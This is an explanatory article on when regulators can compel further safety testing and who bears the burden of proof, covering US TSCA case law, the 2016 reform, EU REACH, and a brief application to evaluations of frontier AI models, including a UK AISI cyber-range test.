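# When authorities can require further safety testing of AI models, and who must show grounds for concern

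## What a testing trigger is, and what it means to carry the burden of proof

A testing trigger is the condition an authority must meet before it can require further tests of a product. Some safety laws have no such condition because they require tests of every product before sale. Under others, officials cannot require tests until they can point to a reason for concern. Chemicals regulators in the United States have used testing triggers since 1976, and lawmakers there and in Europe have more recently begun to apply the idea to the most capable AI models.

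American law assigns the burden of proof differently for medicines and industrial chemicals. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without government approval. The application must include full reports of the studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness. Officials must refuse it if those studies "do not show that such drug is safe", so even a harmless drug stays off the market if nobody has studied it.

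Under the U.S. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), by contrast, an industrial chemical already in commerce could stay on sale for decades even if nobody had studied whether it was dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests only if it found either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and people or the environment came into substantial contact with it. In both cases, the EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary to fill the gap.

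### Four separate questions

Roughly, the burden of proof lies with the company for medicines and with the government for chemicals, but this description combines four questions that a legislature can answer separately.

The default is whether a product stays on or off the market while nobody has proved anything about it. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence on a question, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The party that runs and pays for the tests need not be the one that carries the burden. The burden decides the outcome when the evidence is thin or mixed, as it usually is for a new product, and hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming.

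The history of American drug law shows that the default and the burden of proof can change at different times. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, recounts that under the first federal drug law, of 1906, the government had to show that a drug's label was false and misleading before it could take the drug off the market. After 1912 it could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if it proved that the seller intended to defraud, which was hard to do. For example, a former shirt salesman promoted Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. At trial, the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury still found for the salesman.

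In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine killed 107 people, Congress moved the burden of proof to manufacturers, who now had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act on an application within a set period, the drug was approved automatically. In 1962, Congress required the FDA to expressly approve each application and required companies to supply evidence of effectiveness as well as safety. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court accordingly placed the burden of proving both on the drug's sponsor, so the FDA can refuse a drug without proving that it is useless.

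Standards of proof vary just as much. For a drug's effectiveness, the U.S. Code requires "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The phrase "may present" in the 1976 chemicals act sets a much lower standard. In a 1988 ruling, summarised in ELR's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, a federal appeals court accepted that the EPA needs a lower probability of harm to order a test than to restrict a chemical, though it must have more than a "mere hunch". Evidence of this kind, which suggests that a product may be dangerous but doesn't prove it, amounts to grounds for concern.

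The EPA had to justify a test under the 1976 act, but the companies that made or processed the chemical had to carry it out, pay for it and submit the data. Several companies could appoint one of their number, or an outside laboratory, to do the work for all of them. A company exempted because a competitor had already done the tests had to reimburse the competitor for part of the cost. Drug companies bear both the burden of proof and the cost of testing, and since 1992 they have also paid fees towards the FDA's review of their applications. A government body can also run the test itself, which is common with AI.

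### Ordering a test, reading the result, restricting the product

The burden of proof can also fall on different parties at different steps of the same procedure. An authority first orders a test, then interprets the result, and may finally restrict the product.

Even the strict rules for medicines sometimes put the burden of proof on the government. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA its earlier test results and the design of the trial. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless officials impose a "clinical hold", usually because they have determined that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants.

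The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose an animal study of a compound finds slightly more tumours than expected, but too few to rule out chance. If the compound is a medicine awaiting approval, the application fails because the study does not show that it is safe. If it is an industrial chemical already on sale, sales continue because the study does not show that it is dangerous. The outcomes can differ even if scientists agree on all the data.

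The rules for restricting a product can also differ from the rules for letting it onto the market. Once the FDA has approved a drug, it cannot withdraw the approval merely because it has come to doubt the original studies. It needs clinical experience, new tests or other data. This new evidence does not have to prove the drug harmful, as long as it and the older evidence together leave the drug no longer "shown to be safe". Once the government has produced new evidence, the manufacturer again bears the burden of showing that the drug is safe. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, officials may suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

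The EPA must determine that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk before restricting it, according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, a summary for Congress by Yen and Bowers (2021). They count few restrictions on chemicals that were in commerce before 1976. The burden of proof contributed to this but is unlikely to be the only reason, since the agency also faced demanding procedures and a court ruling against its asbestos ban.

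### Hazard, exposure and the testing of AI models

Regulators distinguish hazard, the harm a thing can do, from exposure, the extent to which people or systems come into contact with it. Risk depends on both. A highly toxic compound in a sealed vessel may pose less risk than a mildly toxic one in drinking water. The two routes to a test under the 1976 act reflected this distinction. The EPA could require testing because a chemical might pose a risk, or because of large-scale production and exposure, without any evidence that the chemical was harmful.

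AI policy has something close to that exposure route. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the amount of computing power used in training. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They suggested a very large amount of computing power as an initial marker, while noting that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. Like a chemical's production volume, computing power is easy to measure and helps identify which products to examine, but it gives no direct evidence of harm.

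Researchers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as help with a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment still leaves a person without the centrifuges needed to do it. A useful evaluation therefore has to specify the harm, the person who might cause it, what that person could already do, and which obstacle the model removes.

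*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes one such evaluation. AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a "cyber range", or simulated computer network built for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with the sort of protections a careful company would install and no deliberately planted way in. Each model started from a machine with access to the network but no login credentials, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

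GPT-6.2 Astra finished the task in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Results are often less clear-cut. An earlier and easier range involved a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's testing, one model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on that range and another in 3 of 10. Whether 3 in 10 is cause for alarm depends on the standard of proof, which the test does not set.

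The Zero Energy result is mainly evidence about hazard. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The risk also depends on who can get hold of the models, whether the safeguards hold, and how well real companies defend themselves. Because the test left these questions open, an official would have difficulty proving that GPT-6.2 Astra endangers the public, but a developer who had to prove that it doesn't would need to account for 12 successes out of 12. An order for further testing requires only grounds for concern, and the result seems to provide ample grounds.

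### Three types of regime

Most systems of safety testing fit one of three types, though a single statute can mix them. The simplest type requires testing everything before release, as with medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a version of this for AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). Developers of the most capable models would have to pass an approval "gate" before putting them on the market, and would bear the burden of proof. The institute acknowledged that the cost of compliance could favour large companies. It also saw a difficulty specific to AI, because the FDA judges a device for a narrow purpose and a general-purpose model has none.

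Another type is testing on grounds for concern. The product stays on the market, and the authority may order tests only when it has the grounds that the trigger requires, as with existing chemicals under the 1976 act. Companies don't have to pay to test harmless products, and a small agency can concentrate on the suspicious ones if it can tell which those are.

The remaining type requires every producer to supply a fixed set of baseline information, whether or not anyone is worried, with extra tests if concerns arise. European chemicals law works broadly like this. The baseline information mainly helps officials decide where to look harder, and it need not prove that the product is safe. Parts of the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would serve the same purpose without requiring developers to get approval. Developers would notify regulators of large training runs and document their models and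 data, and regulators could demand further evidence.

### The circularity problem

Under any law that makes testing depend on grounds for concern, the authority may need the test to get the evidence that would justify it. The Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation (2023), two advocacy groups that supported the EPA in a court case over a test order, called this a "Catch-22" in the 1976 act. They quoted James Jones, then a senior EPA official, who had told Congress that the agency wanted data because it did not know the answer, but "you need to know something before you compel it". By their count, the agency issued fewer than one testing rule a year on average, and none in the first seven years. This was partly because the EPA also had to go through a full rulemaking for each demand, which could take years and invite lawsuits. It is unclear from the low total how much each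 obstacle contributed. Congress eased both in 2016.

An authority can sometimes require testing without already having the evidence that testing would produce. A low standard of proof lets it act on partial evidence, a trigger based on exposure or computing power requires no evidence of harm, and a duty to provide baseline data produces some evidence in advance. Independent researchers can also supply evidence the authority lacks, but this is easier for chemicals than for AI. A university toxicologist can buy a solvent and study it, whereas an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers. Outsiders can generally test it only if the developer gives them access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

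## United States chemicals law: the agency must first show possible risk

Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) lets the EPA require testing of industrial chemicals. The agency must first make several findings and support them with evidence that can survive a challenge in court.

### The findings behind a testing requirement

Under the risk route, one of two routes to a test, the agency must show that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, that risk can arise at any stage of a chemical's life, from manufacture to disposal. The act does not define an unreasonable risk, as Yen and Bowers point out, but the agency and the industry have both accepted in court that it depends on toxicity and exposure together.

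On both routes, the EPA must also find that existing data are insufficient and that testing is necessary. If existing studies already let the agency predict a chemical's effects, it cannot order another, however alarming those studies are. The EPA can therefore use the risk route only when it has enough information to suspect that a chemical is harmful but not enough to judge its risk.

Under the exposure route, the agency makes findings about quantity instead of a finding of possible risk. It must find that the chemical is or will be produced in substantial quantities, and that either substantial quantities enter the environment or there is or may be "significant or substantial human exposure".

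Once the EPA has made all the findings on either route, it must require testing under section 4. In practice, it has always had much choice over which chemicals to examine. The Interagency Testing Committee, a group of scientists from several federal agencies, recommends candidates. The EPA then has a year to begin the process or publish its reasons for not doing so.

### How much suspicion is enough: the 1988 case

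The leading case on the risk route is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), which manufacturers use up entirely in making metal soaps and other industrial products, so nothing on sale contains it. The committee recommended EHA for testing in May 1984, and the EPA issued its final rule in November 1986. The rule required companies to dose animals daily for 90 days, dose pregnant animals to look for harm to the fetus, and trace how the body handles the chemical.

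The EPA had several pieces of evidence on hazard, none of them strong. Studies had found fetal malformations and liver changes in animals given EHA. In one experiment on fetal toxicity, the incidence was 71.1% among exposed animals and 4.4% among the controls. But the doses in the main fetal studies were 10 to 30 times what a worker might receive, and the EPA conceded that one of the studies it relied on was "inappropriate for assessing human risk". The EPA also argued by analogy with valproic acid, which has a similar structure to EHA and can harm developing embryos.

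The EPA had no measurements of workers' contact with EHA, so it inferred contact from the way companies handled the chemical. About 400 workers dealt with 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, at two manufacturing plants and roughly 100 processing plants. Some of them filled drums, took samples or cleaned equipment. No federal rule required gloves, and the smell was too mild to deter contact. After hearing from the industry, the agency lowered its estimate of exposure to occasional spills, each exposing a worker to as much as 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

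The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, and four companies asked the court to strike down the rule. They argued that the EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. They also argued that once companies produced evidence against exposure, the agency had to answer with direct evidence of exposure. In their view, rare, brief exposure could never justify a test. To show that workers were protected, they submitted a survey of glove use and an Eastman Kodak experiment in which no EHA passed through gloves immersed in it for seven hours.

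The court rejected all three arguments. On the standard of proof, it compared section 4 with section 6, under which the EPA could restrict a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Section 6 required only a "reasonable basis" for that conclusion, which the judges thought no stricter than "more likely than not". Congress had clearly meant testing to be easier to order than restriction, so the court concluded that "may present" set a lower standard. A House committee had similarly said in 1976 that if the agency could already determine that a chemical presented the risk, it should regulate the chemical instead of testing it.

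The same committee had also ruled out "mere conjecture or speculation". The judges concluded that Congress had left the EPA to decide how much evidence was enough between conjecture and "more likely than not". They accepted the agency's standard, which requires a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that some exposure occurs and that the chemical is toxic enough at that level of exposure to present an unreasonable risk.

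The court also let the EPA prove exposure by inference. The agency would have to rebut the industry's evidence only if that evidence showed that exposure was merely a theoretical possibility, and the glove survey made exposure seem more likely. The researchers did not visit sites or question workers, and they told managers that their answers would be used in comments on a proposed rule. Even so, a quarter of the companies that responded reported occasional skin contact, and a fifth did not monitor whether workers wore gloves. The Kodak experiment covered two glove materials, while workers wore five kinds of glove, including cotton ones with leather palms.

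The EPA had already concluded that a single exposure to a chemical of this type might harm a fetus. With hundreds of workers handling EHA, even occasional accidental contact could pose a risk.

The court's treatment of the weak animal studies bears most directly on the circularity problem. The industry treated the studies' flaws as a reason not to require tests, but the judges saw them as a reason to require better ones, since section 4 exists for cases in which the data are insufficient. If high-dose studies could not justify a test, they reasoned, the EPA would have to wait until the government paid for a study at realistic doses or a private researcher happened to publish one.

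The court held only that the EPA's reading of "may present" was permissible. It applied a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024 but left earlier rulings based on it in place.

The "more-than-theoretical" standard also covers only how likely the risk must be. TSCA separately requires "substantial evidence" in the record, and courts review that evidence more closely than they do for most agency decisions. The EPA therefore needs thorough documentation even to show a modest probability. Another appeals court, quoted in the ruling, said the agency must demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

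In a 1987 case involving Shell, a different appeals court sent a test rule back so that the EPA could consider further evidence of exposure. Production took place in an enclosed environment, and the court called the case close without the new evidence, but it did not decide how strong the evidence had to be. In practice, the EPA has accepted weaker evidence of exposure where the evidence of toxicity is stronger, provided both exceed the minimum, which it calls a "see-saw" approach.

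### The exposure route: the cumene case

The exposure route seems to avoid the circularity problem, and the Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1990) shows how far it does. The case concerned cumene, a chemical used to make phenol and acetone that also occurs in crude oil and car exhaust. The United States produced about 3.3 billion pounds of it in 1984.

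The EPA first proposed testing cumene on two grounds, possible risk and exposure. The industry then submitted negative test results and cast doubt on a study that had suggested a danger of cancer and mutations. The agency dropped its finding of possible risk and based its 1988 final rule on exposure alone. It estimated that plants released 3 million pounds of cumene into the air each year, that 700 to 800 workers had contact with it, and that about 13.5 million people lived near the plants. The industry put the releases at about 844,000 pounds. The court preferred the EPA's figure as a reasonable rough estimate and said that the word "substantial" did not call for precision.

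The industry also argued that a quantity should count as substantial only if it could be expected to cause harm, assuming the chemical were highly toxic. The judges found this plausible on its face but did not accept it, because the exposure route does not mention risk or toxicity. The other findings the EPA must make do concern health. If existing data allow the EPA to predict that a chemical will do no harm, it cannot order tests, however much of the chemical companies produce.

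The EPA lost on a different point, because it had never explained what it meant by "substantial". In 1981 it had said that strict numerical definitions were "neither feasible nor desirable" at that stage and promised to decide case by case. Nine years later it still had not published any criteria. The court sent the rule back for an explanation but left it in force, partly because companies had probably finished the first round of tests. Under the exposure route, the agency therefore does not have to show hazard, but it must still explain how much exposure is enough and why.

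### How few chemicals the EPA tested by compulsion

Although both courts accepted most of the EPA's reasoning, compulsory tests remained rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that the EPA and the Interagency Testing Committee had identified less than 1% of more than 60,000 chemicals for testing. Stephenson's 2006 Senate testimony for the GAO, *Chemical Regulation*, reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when its reviews began in 1979.

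Stephenson attributed this to the cost and time of obtaining data, which fell on the EPA, not the companies. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* testimony also listed the circularity problem among the EPA's long-standing difficulties. The two court cases suggest that making a test rule could be slow. The EPA took about two and a half years to go from the committee's recommendation to a final rule on EHA, and more than three and a half years for cumene. Each rule covered a single chemical and led to a lawsuit.

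These counts do not show how many dangerous chemicals went untested. The GAO noted in 1990 that nobody had listed the chemicals that did not need tests, so there was no good estimate of how many did. The total of 62,000 may also overstate the task. According to Yen and Bowers, the inventory later grew to more than 86,000 chemicals, but the EPA found that companies had made or processed just over 41,000 of them between 2006 and 2016.

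The EPA also obtained data through its High Production Volume Challenge Program, under which companies volunteered test data on chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. According to the GAO, the programme covered about 2,800 chemicals, but the industry had not agreed to provide data for more than 200 of them. Companies therefore volunteered to provide data on many more chemicals than the EPA had required them to test. The weakness of a voluntary programme is that companies with something to hide can decline to take part.

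Test data were also less useful while the EPA had difficulty acting on them. According to a GAO count summarised by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005), the agency had regulated only five chemicals or chemical groups under section 6. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned much of an asbestos rule that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), the court faulted the agency for neglecting less burdensome alternatives to a ban and for inadequately analysing costs and benefits. The EPA made little use of section 6 for existing chemicals after that.

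### The 2016 reform

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act amended TSCA in June 2016. On the risk route, the EPA no longer needs a full rulemaking to require tests. It can instead issue a test order, which legally binds particular companies, or reach an agreement with them. The exposure route still requires a full rulemaking.

The larger change is an additional testing power. The EPA may now require new information if it determines that the information is "necessary" for certain tasks, such as a review of a new chemical or a risk evaluation of an existing one. It does not have to find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that companies produce it in large quantities.

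The EPA still needs grounds for concern, but at an earlier stage. Under the amended section 6, it sorts existing chemicals into high and low priority. A chemical has high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. That designation starts a risk evaluation, which the agency must finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. The EPA must decide whether the risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and if it is, the agency must regulate the chemical. Once an evaluation has started, its needs can justify several different tests.

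Congress requires the EPA to prepare a Statement of Need each time it uses the new power. The statement must explain why the agency needs the information, describe how it used the information reasonably available, and justify any tests on vertebrate animals. If the EPA issues an order, it must also explain why it did not choose a rule or an agreement. It must generally use screening tests or review existing information before requiring more advanced tests.

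The EPA can also order tests to decide a chemical's priority, but it must set that priority within 90 days of receiving the results. It may not use this power to create a "minimum information requirement", which Yen and Bowers describe as a fixed set of information that companies would have to submit without review of whether all of it was needed. With this limit, Congress kept the power from becoming a baseline data duty like the one in European chemicals law.

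### The burden that remains: the 2024 Vinyl Institute case

The D.C. Circuit ruled against the EPA in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the first court opinion on the new power according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024). The case concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, which the EPA had given high priority in December 2019. In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to test the chemical's long-term effects on earthworms and on the reproduction of birds. The bird test involved mixing the chemical into the feed of northern bobwhite quail, and the EPA estimated that the test would cost $288,283.

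The Vinyl Institute, a trade organisation acting for the companies, challenged only the bird test. It argued, among other things, that the EPA first had to show that birds were exposed to potentially toxic levels of the chemical. The court disagreed because the "more-than-theoretical" standard from 1988 is an interpretation of the words "may present", which do not appear in the new testing power. The EPA needed only to show that the information was necessary for its risk evaluation, which covered birds. The court considered it sufficient that the EPA had an old study in which the chemical was toxic to chick embryos, monitoring data showing the chemical in water and soil, and no data on long-term effects in birds.

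The court also accepted the EPA's reason for choosing an order over a rulemaking, which was that an order was faster. Only two of the three judges joined the parts of the opinion on exposure and on the choice of an order.

The EPA lost because it had not fully explained its reasoning in public. It had data on long-term effects in mammals but did not explain in the order why these could not be applied to birds. An official explained only after the lawsuit began that birds and mammals differ too much in anatomy and physiology. The EPA also stated in the order, without details, that no computer model or other alternative could replace the animal test. It had considered several alternatives, including one that predicted hazards only for aquatic species, but it explained their limits only in an internal spreadsheet and a legal brief. The cost estimate was also in an unpublished file, and the EPA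 had not considered whether laboratories would be available.

The court held that the EPA could not rely on evidence it had kept from the public until the litigation. It threw out the order and sent the matter back to the agency, even though it agreed that the agency needed the data on birds.

The decision also clarified that once the EPA has met its obligations and issued an order, the burden passes to the companies. They can run the test, or submit existing studies and argue that these are enough. The EPA has cancelled some testing requirements after receiving such studies. The Vinyl Institute had commissioned a scientific report but did not submit it at that stage, and the court later refused to consider it.

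Overall, the 2016 reform lightened and changed the EPA's burden. The agency no longer has to produce evidence that a chemical may be dangerous each time it wants a test, but it must show publicly which information is missing, why it matters and why existing information is not enough. This mostly takes careful drafting, and the agency seems to have had most of the necessary material in its files. The burden is still significant, since more than two years passed between the order and the ruling.

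### New chemicals: "may present" and "not likely to present"

Section 5 sets different rules for chemicals that are not yet on the market. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing one and include the safety information it has, but it usually has no duty to produce more. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before notifying the agency, so the EPA used models to predict their toxicity.

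Before 2016 the EPA could choose whether to review a notice. It must now review every one and reach a determination, with consequences that the U.S. Code lays down:

- If the chemical "presents" an unreasonable risk, the EPA must act to protect against it, which can mean a ban or limits on production and use.
- If the information is insufficient, or the chemical "may present" such a risk, or production and exposure will be substantial, the EPA must issue an order that restricts the chemical as far as necessary. The company can start manufacturing only under the terms of the order, even while it is still developing any data required.
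- If the chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, the company can start at once.

If the EPA misses its deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision. When the EPA knows too little about a new chemical, it must restrict the chemical, whereas sales of one already in commerce continue while the agency tries to get a test.

Companies complain that the EPA almost never finds a chemical "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from a law firm that advises chemical companies, reports only 13 such findings in 2026 up to late June, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. In every other review it completed, the EPA found that the chemical or its new use "may present" an unreasonable risk. The lawyers describe this as a skew in the EPA's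 decisions.

The wording of the act probably explains some of this. "May present" is a low standard that Congress wrote in 1976 so that the EPA could ask for tests. To find a chemical "not likely" to present a risk, officials need some confidence that it is safe, which is difficult when nobody has tested it. The outcome also depends on which uses they regard as reasonably foreseeable, where they have more discretion. An order need not be severe, since the EPA may restrict a chemical only as far as necessary.

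Delay may be the bigger problem for companies. The EPA had 571 notices and related applications waiting on June 1, 2026, slightly fewer than in January, and it still exceeds the 90-day limit. A backlog harms companies more under section 5 than under section 4, because section 5 keeps the chemical off the market in the meantime.

### The position in 2026

The EPA used its new power for several years after the reform. In January 2021 it ordered tests of 1,1,2-trichloroethane's effects on aquatic midges and of workers' exposure to the chemical, in addition to the 2022 order. But as of late June 2026 it had not issued a test order since October 2024, according to Duvall and colleagues, who thought more were unlikely before 2027.

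The next candidates for testing are five chemicals, including vinyl chloride and acetaldehyde, that the EPA designated as high priority in December 2024. Under a separate reporting rule, companies must first hand over the unpublished safety studies they already have. The EPA has postponed the deadline to May 21, 2027, and is considering changes to the rule. Collecting the studies first makes sense because the agency must show in a Statement of Need that existing information is not enough. But the postponement delays any test that the studies might show to be necessary.

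The EPA was also short of time and money. A court-approved agreement required it to finish ten more risk evaluations by the end of 2026, and by late June it had not published a draft of one of them, for 1,1,2-trichloroethane. Its authority to collect fees from companies was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it, and it planned to cut about 61 full-time-equivalent staff from its TSCA work.

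Republicans in Congress had meanwhile drafted changes to the act. A House committee released its version in January 2026 and a Senate committee followed in February. Neither draft had become a formal bill by late June, and Democrats had shown little enthusiasm for either. A separate bill that Senator Ricketts introduced in April, the Sound Science Act, would revise the testing requirements and expand judicial review.

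Under the Senate draft, as Latham & Watkins describe it, the EPA would need a "cognizable basis" for treating a use of a chemical as reasonably foreseeable, and could not rely on "merely hypothetical circumstances". If a company showed that effective protective measures were in wide and routine use, the agency would have to presume that workers use them unless it had evidence to the contrary. In the EHA case, the EPA could infer exposure partly from the absence of a rule requiring gloves. Under the draft, it would more often need evidence that workers go without them.

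The House draft would significantly change test orders and also raise the standard of proof in risk evaluations. According to Latham & Watkins, the EPA would have to leave out any hazard or exposure with a less than even chance of creating an unreasonable risk. This is in effect the "more likely than not" standard that the industry proposed for testing in 1988. The draft would apply it later, when the EPA evaluates the risk, but it could still affect testing. The new power covers only information necessary for an evaluation, so the EPA would find it harder to justify testing for hazards that the evaluation must leave out.

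## European chemicals law: basic data from all, further tests on potential risk

In December 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It requires companies to supply a standard set of data on the substances they make or import in quantity, a baseline requirement that Congress later refused to give the EPA. Authorities can then demand further tests only if they have grounds for concern.

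Earlier European law, like the American act, treated old and new chemicals differently. Companies could keep selling the roughly 100,000 substances on the market by September 1981 without testing them. For a newer substance, a company had to notify the authorities and supply test results once it sold more than 10 kilograms a year, so it was often cheaper to keep using an old, untested chemical than to develop a new one. From 1993 public authorities were responsible for assessing the risks of the old substances, but they put only about 140 on their priority lists. REACH replaced this system and applied the same rules to old and new substances, although companies had until 2018 to register the old ones they sold in smaller amounts.

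### Registration: "no data, no market"

Under a provision headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell a substance in the EU without registering it first. The duty covers anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year (Fasey and Bolzonello 2019, *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation*). To register, the company sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Industry must gather the information as well as submit it, according to *EU REACH regulation*, an article from SCI, a learned society for the chemical industry.

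The standard data requirements start at 1 tonne a year and grow at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At 1 tonne, they include a test of whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria. Tests on mammalian cells and a first screening for harm to reproduction follow at 10 tonnes, and a study of pregnant animals at 100. Tonnage is a rough measure of exposure, as production volume is in American law, but European officials don't have to make a finding about it or defend one in court.

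Companies do not have to run every test themselves. Those that register the same substance submit most of their data jointly, and REACH forbids them to repeat a vertebrate animal test that a competitor has already done, so the later company pays a share of the cost. A company can also leave out a test if it can justify predicting the substance's effects from data on a similar one, a method called "read-across".

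ECHA gives a company a registration number once the company has supplied the required information. It does not decide whether the substance is safe, so registration differs from the approval that a new medicine needs. At this step ECHA checks only whether the file is complete, and the regulation bars it from judging the quality or adequacy of the data.

### How much the files are worth

ECHA at first left the completeness check to software. According to Fasey and Bolzonello, who both worked for ECHA's Board of Appeal, the program confirmed only that the relevant fields contained text. ECHA also gave companies a copy of the program, so they could check in advance whether a file would pass. A company that typed meaningless text into every field could therefore put its substance on the market.

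The Board of Appeal, an independent body within ECHA that hears companies' challenges, ended this practice in 2016 in a dispute over the registration of charcoal. It ruled that a complete file must address all the requirements and contain meaningful information. ECHA then had staff screen some new files by hand and rechecked some old ones.

ECHA judges the quality of the data in a separate procedure, the compliance check. At first the regulation required it to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. In 2020 the Commission raised the minimum to 20%, to be reached in stages. If a file lacks information on the standard list, ECHA can order the company to supply it, and ECHA needs no evidence that the substance is dangerous to do so.

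These checks also matter to the second layer of the system, because the baseline data are supposed to help officials find the substances that deserve a closer look. If a file has many gaps, the missing data may include the sign that would have prompted one.

### Substance evaluation: asking for more than the standard list

Under substance evaluation, authorities can request information beyond the standard list. ECHA publishes a rolling plan of substances that raise concern, and each is examined by the authority of one member state.

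For example, ECHA put triclosan, an antibacterial used as a preservative in cosmetics, on the plan in 2012 because of concerns that it might persist in the environment, build up in living things and disrupt hormones. The Dutch authority, working with the Danish one, drafted a request for further tests and sent it to the manufacturer, BASF Grenzach, in March 2013. After the company commented, the Dutch circulated a revised draft, and four other national authorities and ECHA proposed changes. A committee of all the member states agreed unanimously on the text in June 2014, and ECHA adopted it that September.

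ECHA asked for a test of how fast triclosan breaks down in lake, river or sea water, a study of its effects on the developing brain in rats, and a study of sexual development in fish. BASF Grenzach had to pay for all three because it was the only company that had registered triclosan.

The regulation does not spell out how strong a concern must be to justify such a request. The Board of Appeal worked out the answer case by case, drawing on the regulation's aims and on the principles of proportionality and precaution. The EU's General Court (2019) confirmed the result when BASF Grenzach challenged the triclosan request. ECHA must establish three things:

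- The substance poses a potential risk to health or the environment, judging by hazard and exposure together.
- That potential risk needs to be clarified.
- The information requested has a realistic possibility of leading to better risk management.

In a 2020 article that ECHA reproduces on its website, Fasey and Bolzonello explain how the Board applies these conditions. ECHA needs some credible evidence of a potential risk, but it does not have to show that the risk exists, because the purpose of the request is to find out. Companies and ECHA often disagree about whether there is such evidence. ECHA can ask for a test when some studies suggest a hazard and others contradict them. If the evidence of hazard is strong, or the harm would be severe, it needs less evidence of exposure, and vice versa. This is close to the EPA's "see-saw" approach.

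The third condition, which is less familiar from American law, requires the authority to consider in advance what it might do with the answer, so a request that would only satisfy scientific curiosity fails. The Board has added that ECHA must be able to show that the particular test can clarify the concern, and must tell companies what information it wants and how to provide it.

### Who has to prove what on appeal

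ECHA must show in its decision that all three conditions hold. If a company appeals, however, the company must show that ECHA made a mistake. BASF Grenzach argued before the General Court that the Board had in this way reversed the burden of proof, and that it should have evaluated triclosan afresh instead of only looking for errors in ECHA's reasoning.

The court did not require a fresh evaluation. BASF Grenzach had cited, for example, two older studies that found no harm to the reproductive organs. ECHA had already explained that this finding proved little because the researchers did not give the animals triclosan during the critical periods before and after birth. The company repeated that the studies existed but did not answer this objection, and the court held that the Board was entitled to reject the argument.

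On the same day, the court decided a case in which Germany made almost the opposite complaint. The Board had partly annulled a request concerning BENPAT, a rubber additive, and Germany argued that the Board should not have examined the science, which was for the member states to assess. The court disagreed, holding that the Board may review scientific questions, and more closely than the EU courts would, but should mainly confine itself to the arguments the company raises. ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions* summarises both cases.

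In practice, a company rarely wins by producing an expert who disagrees with ECHA, and does better to argue that ECHA left out a step. A difference of scientific opinion is not an error, and the Board regards it as one of the things that testing can settle. A European request is therefore harder to overturn on scientific grounds than the formal allocation of the burden suggests.

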